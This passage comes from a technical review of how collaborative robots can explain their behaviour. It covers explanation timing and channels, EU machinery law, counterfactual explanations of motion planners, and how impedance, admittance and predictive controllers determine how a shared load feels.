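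Handovers are closer to physical interaction. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, showed 372 people a robot that failed to hand over a cup because the cup was slightly out of reach. Depending on the version, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. In half of the versions it also shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every version. They read the headshake as disobedience and couldn't tell what the arm movements were for. Han and Yanco had meant the arm movements as hints that the cup was out of reach.

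When Han and Yanco asked why the robot should explain, 26.3% of participants said that the robot hadn't met their expectations. Another 22% wanted confirmation that it could do the task and would do it correctly, and 11.6% wanted to fix the robot or get it fixed. Another 5.6% wanted to correct their own behaviour so that the robot would work. This last reason could matter more when a person and a robot carry something together, because the person's push helps move the load.

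All these participants judged robots they weren't working with, and the handover and seven-situation studies used videos. Asking for an explanation takes a viewer no effort, whereas a worker has to take it in while holding a load. In Verena Szojak's more realistic think-aloud study, presented at the HRI 2026 conference on human-robot interaction, participants voiced their thoughts while assembling a bicycle with a six-axis cobot, an arm meant for work alongside people. According to *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026), an account by Pro²Future, the Austrian research centre she represented, workers needed continuous feedback on the robot's current state, preferred guidance that fitted the situation to complex or generic explanations, and found short text cues and light signals easy to use.

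Pro²Future's *Adaptive Explainability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025), an earlier report on the centre's cobot research, describes how researchers provoked uncertainty by having the robot sometimes pause, deliver the wrong part or move ambiguously. They recorded participants' pupil size and heart rate alongside their comments. Think-aloud studies are good for finding what confuses people, but not for measuring how common each need for explanation is.

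Continuous feedback is compatible with the finding that normal behaviour needs no explanation. A status light that is always on demands little attention, and the robot can give reasons only when it does something surprising. The designer still has to work out what will surprise people. If the separation rule keeps an arm slow for most of a shift, the worker will soon regard slow movement as normal, and a spoken reason for every slowdown would be very annoying.

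### Before, during or after contact

LeMasurier and colleagues tested whether a robot should explain a failure before or after it happens. In their videos, a mobile robot tried to put a screw in a tray, but the screw bin was empty, somebody had moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach. One version of the robot said only that it couldn't complete its task. A reactive version named the step that had failed. A proactive version monitored the conditions the task depended on and, before attempting a step that would probably fail, explained which condition no longer held.

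Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive version and 49 preferred the reactive one. They rated the timing of the proactive version at 5.52 out of 7, against 4.35 for the reactive version. When the tray was out of reach, 81% of those who heard the proactive explanation identified the cause, compared with 39% for the reactive explanation and 33% for the bare announcement.

These results don't isolate the effect of timing, because the proactive explanations also contained more information about the cause. Participants rated the timing of the bare announcement lower than that of the reactive explanation (3.76 against 4.35), although the robot gave both at the same point, so their ratings of timing seem to depend partly on content. On a second question, about whether the robot should have explained sooner, the two late versions didn't differ significantly and the proactive version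 did better than both, so the earlier timing probably helped too.

Explaining before contact makes most sense for actions the robot has already planned, such as which sleeve it will fit next. A slowdown caused by somebody walking past is harder to explain in advance. Under the separation rule, the panel can't keep moving at 0.5 m/s once a person in its path is closer than 0.935 m. If that person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the gap closes at 2.1 m/s. A one-second warning would have to start when they were about 3 m away. Many people at that distance will turn away before they reach the arm, so the worker would soon learn to ignore the warning.

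During contact, an explanation can still stop the worker from pushing harder, but it has to be short. A ten-word spoken explanation takes 4 seconds. In that time, the panel moves 1 m at its reduced speed and a bystander walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.4 m, so the reason it gives may no longer hold when the sentence ends. A signal that stays on only while the limit applies avoids this problem.

After contact there is time for detail and follow-up questions, and developers and investigators do most of their work then. But the explanation comes too late to change how hard the worker pushed.

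### Speech, text, light, display and touch

Speech works when the worker's hands and eyes are busy, and it allows follow-up questions. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to safety decisions. Speech is slow, though, and a noisy workshop can drown it out.

Short text can give a cause and a number, such as "person 0.7 m away", but the worker has to look up from the load to read it. A light is faster, needs no shared language and is visible to both the worker and the bystander, but people need a chart to decode it if it has more than a few meanings. A larger display can show a path and the obstacle that blocks it, which fits the experts' requests for visualisations, but it works better for an operator at a workstation than for somebody with both hands on a panel.

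The robot can signal through the worker's hands, so the worker doesn't have to look away. A brief vibration could mean "slowing now". But the worker is already using the forces in the panel to judge how it is moving, and might mistake the vibration for a fault. If the controller raises its damping when it detects a tremor, it could also respond to the vibration and make the panel feel heavier, unless the software ignores its own signal. The robot's movement can also act as a signal, but this needs separate treatment because the same movement has to do the task.

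*Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024) proposes adapting the format, detail, length and scope of explanations to each person. In its example, a library robot delivers a book late to a visitor who has a 60% probability of wanting text and a 40% probability of wanting pictures. The paper does not test the framework on users. Varying the format may be fine when explaining a late book, but a safety message should appear in the same place and form every time.

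### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires some machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner "where relevant". Its examples are "what it is going to do and why". The requirement covers only machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that manufacturers design for varying levels of autonomy.

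The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". The duty almost certainly doesn't cover an arm with a fixed admittance law and a fixed separation rule. It would cover a policy that keeps learning in use, and a policy that stops learning before installation is a borderline case.

The worker carrying the panel counts as an operator, a term that also covers people who install, clean or repair the machine. The bystander is only an "exposed person", meaning somebody in a danger zone. The duty to communicate reasons doesn't extend to bystanders, but they may be entitled to a warning signal before the machine starts if the operator can't check that the area is clear and the controls don't prevent a start while somebody is there. Designers must also take account of the psychological stress of sharing a space with the machine.

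Self-evolving machines must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems, and that data must remain available for one year. A separate duty, not limited to self-evolving machines, requires a five-year log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software. "Intervention" here seems to mean somebody altering the machine, since a related clause covers tampering with its software, and probably doesn't include a safety function slowing the arm. Both duties exist "exclusively" so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so a firm that wants logs for debugging or for answering a worker's question has to plan for them itself.

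The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the July 2026 legislative tracker of the trade association AREA (2026). A European Parliament summary gives 14 January, which was the date until a correction in July 2023.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the same regulation, those duties will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation for high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself the machine, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements remain fully applicable in the meantime, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery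 Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from a French occupational-safety body.

### A specification for the panel

The worker wants to know why the panel is moving at 0.25 m/s when the same push normally moves it at 0.5 m/s. This calls for a contrastive explanation, which is an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another. The most useful one includes the bystander's presence and how far away they must be for the panel to return to full speed.

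The deadline for an explanation depends on how soon the worker might push harder. A light should come on within 0.2 seconds, which is a person's reaction time to a touch. Text can follow within a second, though that limit is a design judgement, not a figure from a study.

The software should give the bystander as the reason for the arm's low speed only if the arm would move faster without the cap. The arm wouldn't move faster if the damping had also doubled. The log should therefore include the speed both before and after the cap is applied. Storage isn't a problem, since ten four-byte values recorded 1,000 times a second take up about 1.2 GB in an eight-hour shift. Keeping the data for a year would match the retention period for self-evolving machines, though the law probably doesn't require that for this arm.

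| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is the panel moving at 0.25 m/s rather than 0.5 m/s when I push with 20 N? |
| Person | The worker holding the panel; the bystander can see the same light |
| Decision | Keep pushing at 20 N, and either wait or ask the bystander to step back 25 cm |
| Deadline | Light within 0.2 s of the cap taking effect and text within 1 s; both go off when the cap lifts |
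| Channel | Amber light on the arm beside the panel; text in the worker's line of sight: "Slowed: person 0.7 m away. Full speed at 0.95 m." |
| Record | Time, measured push, damping, guide force, speed before and after the cap, bystander's distance and active limit at 1 kHz; software version and each message shown; all kept for one year |

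## Explaining a planned path or a planner's failure

A light and a distance reading can explain why the panel has slowed down, but not why the arm carries it the long way round a pillar, or why the motion planner found no path and the arm never set off. In both cases the reason lies in a calculation that has already finished and left only a trajectory or a failure message.

Most methods for explaining planners change part of the problem, plan again and check whether the result the person expected now appears. If it does, the change is the explanation. For example, the explanation might be that the arm would have gone left with more computing time, or that it could reach the frame if the frame stood 15 cm closer. Such explanations are called counterfactual because they state what would have had to differ.

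### Dropping constraints until a path appears

Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built two prototype planners that explain their own results and tested them on a simulated one-armed Toyota service robot. The first planner is optimisation-based. When it fails, the user can ask about either the constraints or the starting guess.

If the user asks about constraints, the software solves the problem again with every possible combination of them. Suppose the planner can't bring the panel to the frame while keeping it level and avoiding collisions. The software can keep or drop each of the three constraints (target, level panel, collisions), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 problems, including the one that has just failed. It doesn't drop the target altogether. Instead, it adds a cost that grows with the distance from the target, so the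 hand still ends up as close as possible. Among the solutions that avoid all collisions, it picks the one with the lowest value of

C − βn + γd,

where C is the trajectory's cost, n the number of constraints kept and d the distance from the original target. The designer chooses the positive weights β and γ.

In the researchers' test, the robot had to grasp a water tap, with a limit on how far it could move between waypoints. The planner failed to find a path. According to the software's explanation, a path would exist without the movement limit and with the target moved 0.15 m. An engineer can act on that explanation, but would need to make both changes.

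The number of problems doubles with each added constraint. Ten constraints give 1,024 problems, and at two seconds each the software would need 34 minutes to explain one failure. Some solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint, which indicates how strongly it affects the objective value, but only after finding a solution.

Several relaxations may work equally well, and different values of β and γ could select a different one. One expert who rated this explanation asked whether users should see a single explanation or all possible ones. Showing all of them seems more honest, but with ten constraints the list could be very long.

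### Trying another starting guess

If the user asks about the starting guess, the software tries random guesses until one leads to a path or it reaches a set number of attempts. In the test, the arm had to move from above a table to below it. The planner's usual guess, a straight line between the two configurations, failed to produce a path, but another guess worked. The software reported that the straight-line guess had been "in the basin of attraction of an infeasible local minimum", meaning that small improvements to it led towards a trajectory that still broke a constraint.

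Three of the experts who rated this explanation objected that the planner should have tried several guesses by default. Their objection is reasonable, since a user who only wants the arm to move would rather have the path than the explanation.

If no guess works, the message is "Unfeasible or hard problem". This is honest, but it leaves open whether a path exists.

Letting the user choose the type of explanation is risky. The table problem had a solution that met every constraint, but if the user had asked about constraints, the software might have suggested relaxing one unnecessarily. It would be safer to try new guesses first and consider relaxing constraints only if those fail.

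### Why path A and not path B?

People also ask about paths that succeed but look odd. In Brandão and colleagues' prototype, the user supplies the expected path B as a few waypoints, and the software fills in the rest. It then takes three steps:

1. It checks whether B satisfies all the constraints.
2. If B breaks one, it uses B as a starting guess and looks for a feasible path C, with a penalty for straying from B.
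3. It compares the planner's path A with C (or with B, if B was feasible). If A costs less, that is the explanation. Otherwise, the planner would have needed a starting guess closer to the alternative.

In the test, the robot reached for a handle along a curved path, and the researchers, playing the user, asked why it hadn't approached from the front. They deliberately chose waypoints for the frontal path that made the robot bump into an object behind it. The software found a feasible frontal path close to theirs and reported that the original path scored better on the planning objective.

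This explanation doesn't rule out a frontal approach with a lower cost than both C and A, because the software chose C partly for its closeness to B. The message also doesn't identify which part of the frontal approach raises its cost. The cost in this test was the sum of the squared movements between waypoints, which a user can't easily judge by eye.

The second prototype uses a sampling-based planner, BIT* (Batch Informed Trees), which keeps refining its path until its time runs out. Given 10 seconds to plan a reach towards a shelf, it produced a path, and the user asked why the robot hadn't gone round the left side of the table. The software ran the planner again with a longer time limit and stopped when the path was close enough to the one the user had asked about. This took about 30 seconds, so the explanation was that the planner would have found the left-hand path if it had been given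 30 seconds.

Three experts wanted to know why that path took longer to find, for instance whether it went through a narrow passage. Chance also affects the result, so another 10-second run might have found the left-hand path, and another 30-second run might have missed it. Twenty runs at each budget would show roughly how much the extra time matters, but would take more than 13 minutes.

Supplying path B is hard too. The researchers set its waypoints by hand in configuration space. Two waypoints on a seven-joint arm require 14 joint angles. They acknowledge that this method wouldn't suit non-experts or fast-paced work. Step 2 helps when B is nearly right, but the person may not recognise C as the path they had in mind.

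Pointing to one place is easier than drawing a whole path. For road navigation, Alsheeb and Brandão (2023) developed a way to explain why the fastest route doesn't pass through a waypoint the user picks, according to *Explainable robotics*, a publication list from the research group Civic and Responsible AI. Describing the path in plain language would be easier still. Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) tested whether models that process both images and text can judge if a robot's path fits a stated preference, such as keeping a certain distance from an object. Without extra training, the best of four models was right 71.4% of the time. That is too low for picking out the path a worker meant, but the models they name, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

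### How planning experts rated the explanations

Twenty-nine roboticists rated the four explanations from the tests. Every method got a median rating of 6 out of 7, while the planners they normally use got a median of 4 for how well they explain failures. The raters appear to be the same 29 people who answered the experts' questionnaire, since the number of people, their median experience of four years and the example problems all match. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent support.

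The comparison of 6 with 4 is also loose, because the 4 comes from a general question about planners the participants already used. Nobody compared the new explanations with an ordinary failure message for the same problem, and the participants didn't have to use what they had learned to repair anything. Still, the ratings suggest that the prototypes suit the way experts work. In the questionnaire, Brandão and colleagues found that experts look for reasons by re-solving a problem with changed settings, which is roughly what the prototypes automate.

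### Removing as few obstacles as possible

Minimum constraint removal, which Kris Hauser formulated in 2014, is the problem of finding the smallest set of constraints whose removal opens a path. When the constraints are obstacles, the planner can let its trial paths run through them and record which ones each path crosses. If the left-hand route for the panel crosses a trolley and a crate, and the right-hand route crosses only a toolbox, the explanation is the toolbox. This takes far fewer trials than testing all 1,024 combinations of ten obstacles, most of which are irrelevant to reaching the goal.

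An obstacle should count only once, however often a path crosses it, so the amount the next stretch adds to the total depends on which obstacles the path has already crossed. Ordinary shortest-path methods can't handle that. The problem is NP-hard in general, so a very cluttered scene may need an approximate answer.

*Attainment Regions in Feature-Parameter Space for High-Level Debugging in Autonomous Robots* (2021) points out that a robot usually can't make such a change itself. A worker standing nearby could move the toolbox. The paper also suggests using these explanations for accountability, because they identify causes outside the robot's responsibility. This use requires caution because a planner with a poor starting guess may succeed once somebody clears the toolbox away, even if a path past it existed all along. The explanation would then attribute the failure to the workshop when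 the cause was a weakness in the software.

When a planner can't find a path, moving an object slightly would often make one possible. Liu and Brandão (2024) calculate which objects caused the failure and where they would have to be for a path to exist. One version of their method tries many variations and keeps the best. The other adjusts the trajectory and the objects' positions together, which is 4,000 times faster but succeeds slightly less often.

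Wu and Brandão (2025) instead explain a failure through the robot's design. When an arm can't complete a task, their software finds the smallest design change that would let it, such as longer links. In their user study, people who saw these explanations better understood what the robot was trying to do and why it failed than people who saw the output of other methods. A worker can't lengthen the arm, but if they know it is too short, they don't need to try the task again.

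### Changing the map until path B wins

A planner normally uses known costs to find the lowest-cost path. Inverse optimisation takes the path the person wanted and finds the smallest change in costs that would make it the lowest-cost one. *Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) applies this method to navigation meshes, which are maps that divide walkable ground into polygons. The paper's map labels each polygon as easy or hard, with a cost per metre of 1 on easy ground and 8 on hard ground such as stairs.

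Suppose a planner assigns a cost of 1 to each metre of level floor and 8 to each metre of stairs. Path A is 40 m of level floor, so its cost is 40. Path B is 20 m long, including 5 m of stairs, so its cost is 15 + 5 × 8 = 55. Relabelling a metre of stairs as level floor lowers B's cost by 7. Three such changes lower it to 34, which is less than A's cost, so the explanation for choosing A is those three metres of stairs. If each metre is a separate polygon, any three of the five would do, so there are ten equally short explanations.

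The faster of the researchers' two methods compares B with a growing set of paths instead of every other path at once. It first finds the smallest relabelling that makes B better than the current best path, then plans again. If another path is now best, the method adds that path to the set and repeats. On a map of a university campus with 4,935 points, it never needed more than four rounds. The table compares its average times with those of a single large optimisation and of a general search from task planning, which alters one polygon at a time.

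| Polygons changed in the explanation | Faster method | Single large optimisation | General search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 s | 77 s | 0.2 s |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 73 s | 182 s |
| 14 | 0.5 s | 82 s | 2,950 s |
| 37 | 1.6 s | 84 s | over 3,600 s |

The faster method was up to 175 times as fast as the single optimisation and up to 5,900 times as fast as the general search. The general search was quicker only for very short explanations.

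Nineteen people with experience of planning algorithms then tried the explanations. They repeatedly guessed which of two paths on a map was faster, and after each guess they saw the answer with an explanation. Median accuracy was 0.8 for people who saw one smallest map change each time, and about 0.65 both for those who saw only the difference in cost and for those who saw every equally small change. Brandão and colleagues suspect that the full set, which ran to as many as 27 alternatives, overwhelmed people. Only 12 or 13 people saw each type, so the difference may not appear in a larger study. Still, the result is a reason to show one explanation first, mention that others exist and let the user ask for them.

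These speeds won't carry over directly to a seven-joint arm, where a search-based planner faces billions of cells, not 4,935 points.

### Explaining from what the person believes

Inverse optimisation changes the planner's model until path B would be the best choice, whereas model reconciliation, a method from task planning, changes the person's model of the planner. The software compares the robot's planning model with the person's understanding of it. It then explains path A by giving the smallest set of corrections that would make A the best choice under the person's model too.

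For example, the arm might take a 1.0 m wide panel around a rack instead of through the 1.1 m gap beside it, because the planner requires 0.1 m of clearance on each side. A worker who knows the clearance rule but thinks the gap is still 1.3 m wide needs to hear that somebody has moved the rack, while one who can see that the gap is 1.1 m but doesn't know the rule needs to hear about the clearance.

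Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the method in a mock search-and-rescue task. Twenty-seven participants acted as commanders with an outdated map and judged whether a robot's route was the best available. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. About a third of the time, participants requested one even when the route was already the best on their own map, probably because checking a route is hard work.

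In a separate study, 22 people explained routes by correcting a colleague's map. The twelve who could give as much information as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps. The ten who were asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave only the corrections that mattered.

The robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a route the person already expects, but that route can have a higher path cost. On average, the robot's best routes had a path cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Routes that matched the person's map had a path cost of 16 and needed no corrections, while a compromise had a path cost of 8.5 and needed one.

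The researchers knew what the commanders believed because they had supplied the maps, but there is no similar record of what a worker believes about a robot arm. Brandão and colleagues doubt that the method will be easy to use in motion planning because it is hard to know which collision shapes or constraints a user is unaware of. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, warn that a wrong estimate of someone's beliefs can produce a meaningless explanation, and they consider estimating beliefs in real time an open problem.

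Zou and Borst showed 40 non-experts how a planner searched a two-dimensional map. People answered more questions correctly when they could watch the whole search than when they had only the least detailed view. But their confidence also rose when their answers were wrong, and many were overconfident about one of the two planners. The display needn't slow the robot much, because recording the necessary data added less than 20% to planning time and the software can draw the search afterwards.

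### Plans that combine steps with continuous motion

Carrying a panel combines separate steps, such as gripping and lifting, with quantities that change continuously, such as position and speed. Computer scientists call this a hybrid system. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) answers questions about hybrid plans by turning each question into a new rule and planning again. If the user asks why the arm lifts the panel straight away, the software forbids lifting in the first five seconds, makes a new plan and compares the two. If the new plan takes 14 seconds and the original takes 10, the explanation is that waiting would have added 4 seconds. The user only has to name a condition, which is much easier than drawing a trajectory.

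Failure is harder to explain because planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. A planner may return nothing even though the problem has a solution. Sarwar uses a mathematical check that can prove that no plan exists within set bounds. Such a proof is much more informative to an engineer than the message "Unfeasible or hard problem", which doesn't distinguish an impossible problem from a difficult one.

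To explain why a problem has no solution, Sarwar combines model reconciliation with irreducible infeasible sets. An irreducible infeasible set is a group of constraints that can't all hold at once, but could if any one were removed. Suppose the arm must carry the panel 4 m within 6 seconds at no more than 0.5 m/s. It can cover only 3 m in that time, so the distance, the deadline and the speed limit form such a set. Relaxing any one far enough solves the problem. The arm's force limit isn't involved, so the explanation can omit it.

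Planning experts wanted software to explain this kind of conflict. A program can find one without testing every combination of constraints, by removing them one at a time and putting back only those whose removal makes the problem solvable. For ten constraints, that takes ten tests instead of 1,024. But each test must reliably show when the remaining problem is impossible. Solvers can do this for linear problems, but an optimisation-based motion planner may fail on a solvable problem just because it started from a bad guess.

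Sarwar also splits an unsolvable problem at waypoints that any plan would have to pass through, which narrows down where the problem becomes impossible. The test problems include warehouse automation and water-level monitoring, so the methods still need testing on an arm that shares a load with a person.

### Turning reasons into sentences

In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) asked 100 online participants to rate explanations of robot routes on three 10-by-10 grids, to learn which reasons people find helpful. Some explanations only listed the moves. Others added a reason, such as "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route", or mentioned only critical squares, where the choice of move matters most. In the paper's smaller example grid, square 10 is critical because going east from it leaves an expected distance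 of about 5.7 squares, while going south leaves about 9.7.

Participants said they understood the explanations better when they gave a reason. Mentioning the shortest route also increased their trust, but mentioning flexibility had little effect. Covering only the critical squares saved time but lowered both understanding and trust, and 57.7% preferred the full list of moves, compared with 26.3% for the shorter version. The researchers predicted that combining both reasons with the critical squares would improve understanding, but it did not, and their conclusion is more favourable than this result.

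Participants rated their own understanding, which may explain why they favoured longer explanations. In the navigation-mesh study, where people had to make correct guesses, the extra alternatives didn't help.

A robot can also signal with its movements that it cannot do something, but a sentence can give the cause. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed 45 people videos of a simulated robot failing to fetch household objects. Some saw only which action had failed. Others also saw a reason, such as "because the desired object is too far away", and were significantly better at choosing a remedy.

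The same researchers compared more kinds of message in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), a study with 70 participants. The most effective messages combined the last successful action, the failed action and the reason for the failure. An example is a message that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view. These combined messages helped most with faults people couldn't see.

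The researchers then trained a neural network to write such messages from the robot's recorded state. After training in a kitchen, it produced exactly the right message for simulated failures in an office 81.81% of the time on average. In a test with 41 people, its messages helped participants identify failures about as well as handwritten messages did. This result somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers had picked the best of ten trained networks using the same office simulations.

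The messages are least useful for control failures, which physical interaction most needs explained. Only one of the six causes of failure they cover concerns control. In the 2020 study, the message for that cause was that the robot couldn't reach the object "because the robot's motors are malfunctioning", and it referred to driving across a room, not to moving an arm. The same message would cover a worn gearbox, a badly tuned controller or a delayed sensor reading, which all need different repairs. The network also sometimes misclassified a controller error as an object being too far away or too close to others. A user would then move an object that had nothing to do with the failure.

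Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *Why did I fail?*, criticise this approach for needing training data in which people have labelled the cause of every failure. Their own method needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded. From 20,000 simulated attempts to stack one cube on another, it learns how the cube's position and drop height affect the result. After a failure, it looks for the most similar attempt that would probably have succeeded and reports the difference, for instance that the upper cube was too high and too far to the right. On real robots, the model trained in simulation was 70% accurate for stacking and 72% accurate for dropping a ball into a container. Its explanations are more precise than "controller error", but its predictions are wrong too often for anyone to rely on them without checking.

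### When the person keeps moving

Nobody walked through the scene in the tests by Brandão, Das and Diehl and their colleagues. When a planner chooses the right-hand route around the panel, a bystander might be standing in the gap on the left. If the software needs 30 seconds to work out that the planner would have chosen the left-hand route had the bystander not been there, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could be 48 m away by then. Even if the explanation takes half a second, they could have moved 0.8 m, which may be enough to clear the gap.

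The explanation would still be correct for when the planner chose the route, but it might not apply to the rest of the carry. The software should therefore store the scene, settings and random seed with every plan, and use that record to explain the path. Before showing the explanation, it should check the current scene. If the gap is now clear, the arm should plan again where it safely can, and the worker needs only a short message: "Went right: person in left gap. Gap now clear."

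## Explaining what a feedback controller did

How heavy the panel feels to the worker as it moves depends on the controller, so knowing why the planner chose a path doesn't explain it. If the controller's settings stay fixed, a few numbers are enough to explain its response to almost any push. Its response is harder to explain when the settings change during the task or when the controller acts on a prediction.

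### Reading a spring, a damper and a mass

An engineer can work out how an arm under impedance or admittance control should respond from its stiffness K, damping D and virtual mass M:

| Question | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far will the arm give under a steady push? | F/K | 15 N against 300 N/m: 5 cm |
| How fast will the panel move under a steady push? | F/D | 20 N against 40 N·s/m: 0.5 m/s |
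| How long will it take to get close to that speed? | about 3M/D | 5 kg and 40 N·s/m: 0.375 s |
| Will the arm overshoot when it springs back? | Yes, if D is below 2√(KM) | 300 N/m and 5 kg: below about 77 N·s/m |

Some designers choose settings that are easy to picture. *Admittance-Based Surface Alignment for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Visual Inspection* (Banerjee, Acton and Chen, 2026) describes a camera-carrying inspection arm programmed to move like a ball through a thick liquid. The ball's radius R and the liquid's viscosity μ give a damping of 6πμR, so the settings "carry concrete physical meaning". A ball with a 10 cm radius would need a liquid about 21,000 times as viscous as water to match the panel's damping of 40 N·s/m. The researchers tested how well the camera lined up with a surface (the final error averaged 0.4°), but not whether operators understood the arm better.

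In their controller, the operator's commands and the camera's corrections act as forces on the same ball. With fixed damping, the effects of such forces add up. If the worker pushes the panel with 20 N and a guide force opposes the push with 10 N, the push contributes 0.5 m/s and the guide force −0.25 m/s. Unlike in the SHAP calculation for the push and the bystander, the order in which an engineer adds the forces makes no difference.

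These numbers describe how the designer specified the arm should behave, which may differ from the behavior the worker feels. *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction* (Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen, 2018) calls the first the virtual dynamics and the second the apparent dynamics. In *Towards High-Payload Admittance Control for Manual Guidance with Environmental Contact* (2022), for example, the admittance law calculates damping from the commanded speed, which differs from the arm's actual speed because of delays and the arm's own dynamics. A log might therefore show 20 N of damping force at 0.5 m/s while the panel is still moving at 0.4 m/s.

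Keemink and colleagues also point out that a robot and a person can each be stable alone but unstable in contact. If the panel starts to shake, the cause may be the arm's low virtual mass combined with a stiff grip.

### When the settings change during the task

Once the damping can change too, the effects of the push and the damping on speed no longer simply add. Suppose the worker goes from pushing with 10 N to pushing with 20 N while the controller doubles the damping from 40 to 80 N·s/m. The panel's speed stays at 0.25 m/s. If the push changes first, it raises the speed by 0.25 m/s, and the damping then lowers it by the same amount. In the other order, each effect is only 0.125 m/s. To report how much each change mattered, an engineer has to choose an order.

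Changing the stiffness can change the force without any movement. If someone holds the robot's hand 5 cm from its target at a stiffness of 200 N/m, the hand pushes back with 10 N. If the controller then raises the stiffness to 300 N/m, the force rises to 15 N. The energy in the virtual spring, ½Kx², rises from 0.25 to 0.375 joules, and none of the increase comes from the person.

*Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) notes that when a controller's virtual spring is stiffer in one direction than another, rotating the stiffness changes the stored energy even if the robot stays still. For example, the stiffness might be 300 N/m in one direction and 100 N/m across it. A person who holds the robot's hand 5 cm from its target in the soft direction feels 5 N. If the controller then rotates the stiff direction into line with the displacement,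 the person feels 15 N. An explanation based only on the current settings would account for the 15 N but not for the increase from 5 N.

Extra energy can also make contact unstable, so many controllers limit how the stiffness may change. They aim for passivity, which means that the controller never gives out more energy than it has taken in. For one direction and a constant virtual mass, a sufficient condition is

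½ K̇x² ≤ Dv²,

where K̇ is the rate at which the stiffness rises, x the displacement and v the speed. The left side is the power that stiffening adds, and the right side is the power that damping removes. At 5 cm and 0.1 m/s, with a damping of 60 N·s/m, the stiffness can rise by at most 480 N/m per second. If the person holds the arm still away from its target, v is zero and the stiffness can't rise at all.

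So the arm may fail to stiffen because someone is holding it still, which will seem strange to anyone who doesn't know the rule. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) considers two remedies: limiting how fast the stiffness rises or limiting how far the virtual spring can stretch. Other controllers store the energy that damping has removed in an "energy tank" and use it to stiffen the arm. When the tank is empty, stiffening stops. The arm can then resist two identical pushes a minute apart differently, depending on what it did in between.

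In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026) also let the virtual mass change. Reducing the mass while the arm is moving frees energy for stiffening. In experiments in which people pushed a seven-joint arm, this method followed the requested stiffness more closely than an energy tank did. But it makes the arm's behaviour harder to explain, because the arm may feel lighter to the worker only because the controller was trying to make it stiffer. An engineer would need a log of the requested stiffness, the stiffness actually applied and the energy limit that caused the difference.

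Designers also disagree about which setting to vary. Tebaldi and colleagues' survey of admittance control cites one study that found changing the mass gave the best compromise between stability and human effort, and another that favoured changing the damping. One rule in the survey lowers the damping while the person speeds up and raises it while they slow down. An explanation of why a panel felt heavy therefore has to include the current damping, the rule that set it, and what triggered that rule.

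When a controller has no readable settings, an engineer can fit a simpler model to its behaviour, such as the if-then rules in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*. The software can then simulate the machine under the original controller and again under the rules, and adjust the rules to bring the two motions closer. Comparing motions is sensible for a feedback system because small errors in each command can build up into a very different motion. The tests used simulated users, not people in contact with an arm.

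### Acting on a future that hasn't happened

Model predictive control (MPC) optimises the robot's actions over a short predicted future, applies only the first step, then repeats the process with new measurements a few milliseconds later. Because it predicts, MPC can act before an error occurs, whereas an ordinary spring-and-damper controller reacts to the current displacement.

Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross, and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 0.25/2 = 0.125 m. It has to start braking at that distance, even though it is within its speed limit and has not reached the boundary. In the predicted motion, the arm stops at the boundary half a second later. The boundary constraint explains the braking, but it is active only at that future moment.

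The length of the controller's prediction also matters. If the controller predicts only 0.2 seconds ahead, its prediction covers 0.1 m of travel for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s. The arm would start braking too late and, without another safeguard, would cross the boundary at about 0.22 m/s. An engineer investigating that crossing should trace it to the short prediction rather than to the brakes.

A robot arm's position and speed can give some indication of why it braked, but not if it braked because the software predicted that a bystander would step into its path. If the bystander then turns away, a log of what happened will show the arm braking with nobody in its way. The log therefore has to include the prediction that the controller used at the time.

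Some MPC actions are much simpler to explain. In *Toward Interaction Dynamics*, Cao and Tang (2026) developed an MPC for arms that yield briefly to a push and then return to their planned motion. They showed that, under certain conditions, its first step matches the action of a spring and damper when no limit is active and the controller has detected no lasting outside force. An engineer could then read off a stiffness and a damping as before. In their experiments, the torque limits applied only to the first predicted step, so a torque limit at a later step could not explain any of the arm's actions.

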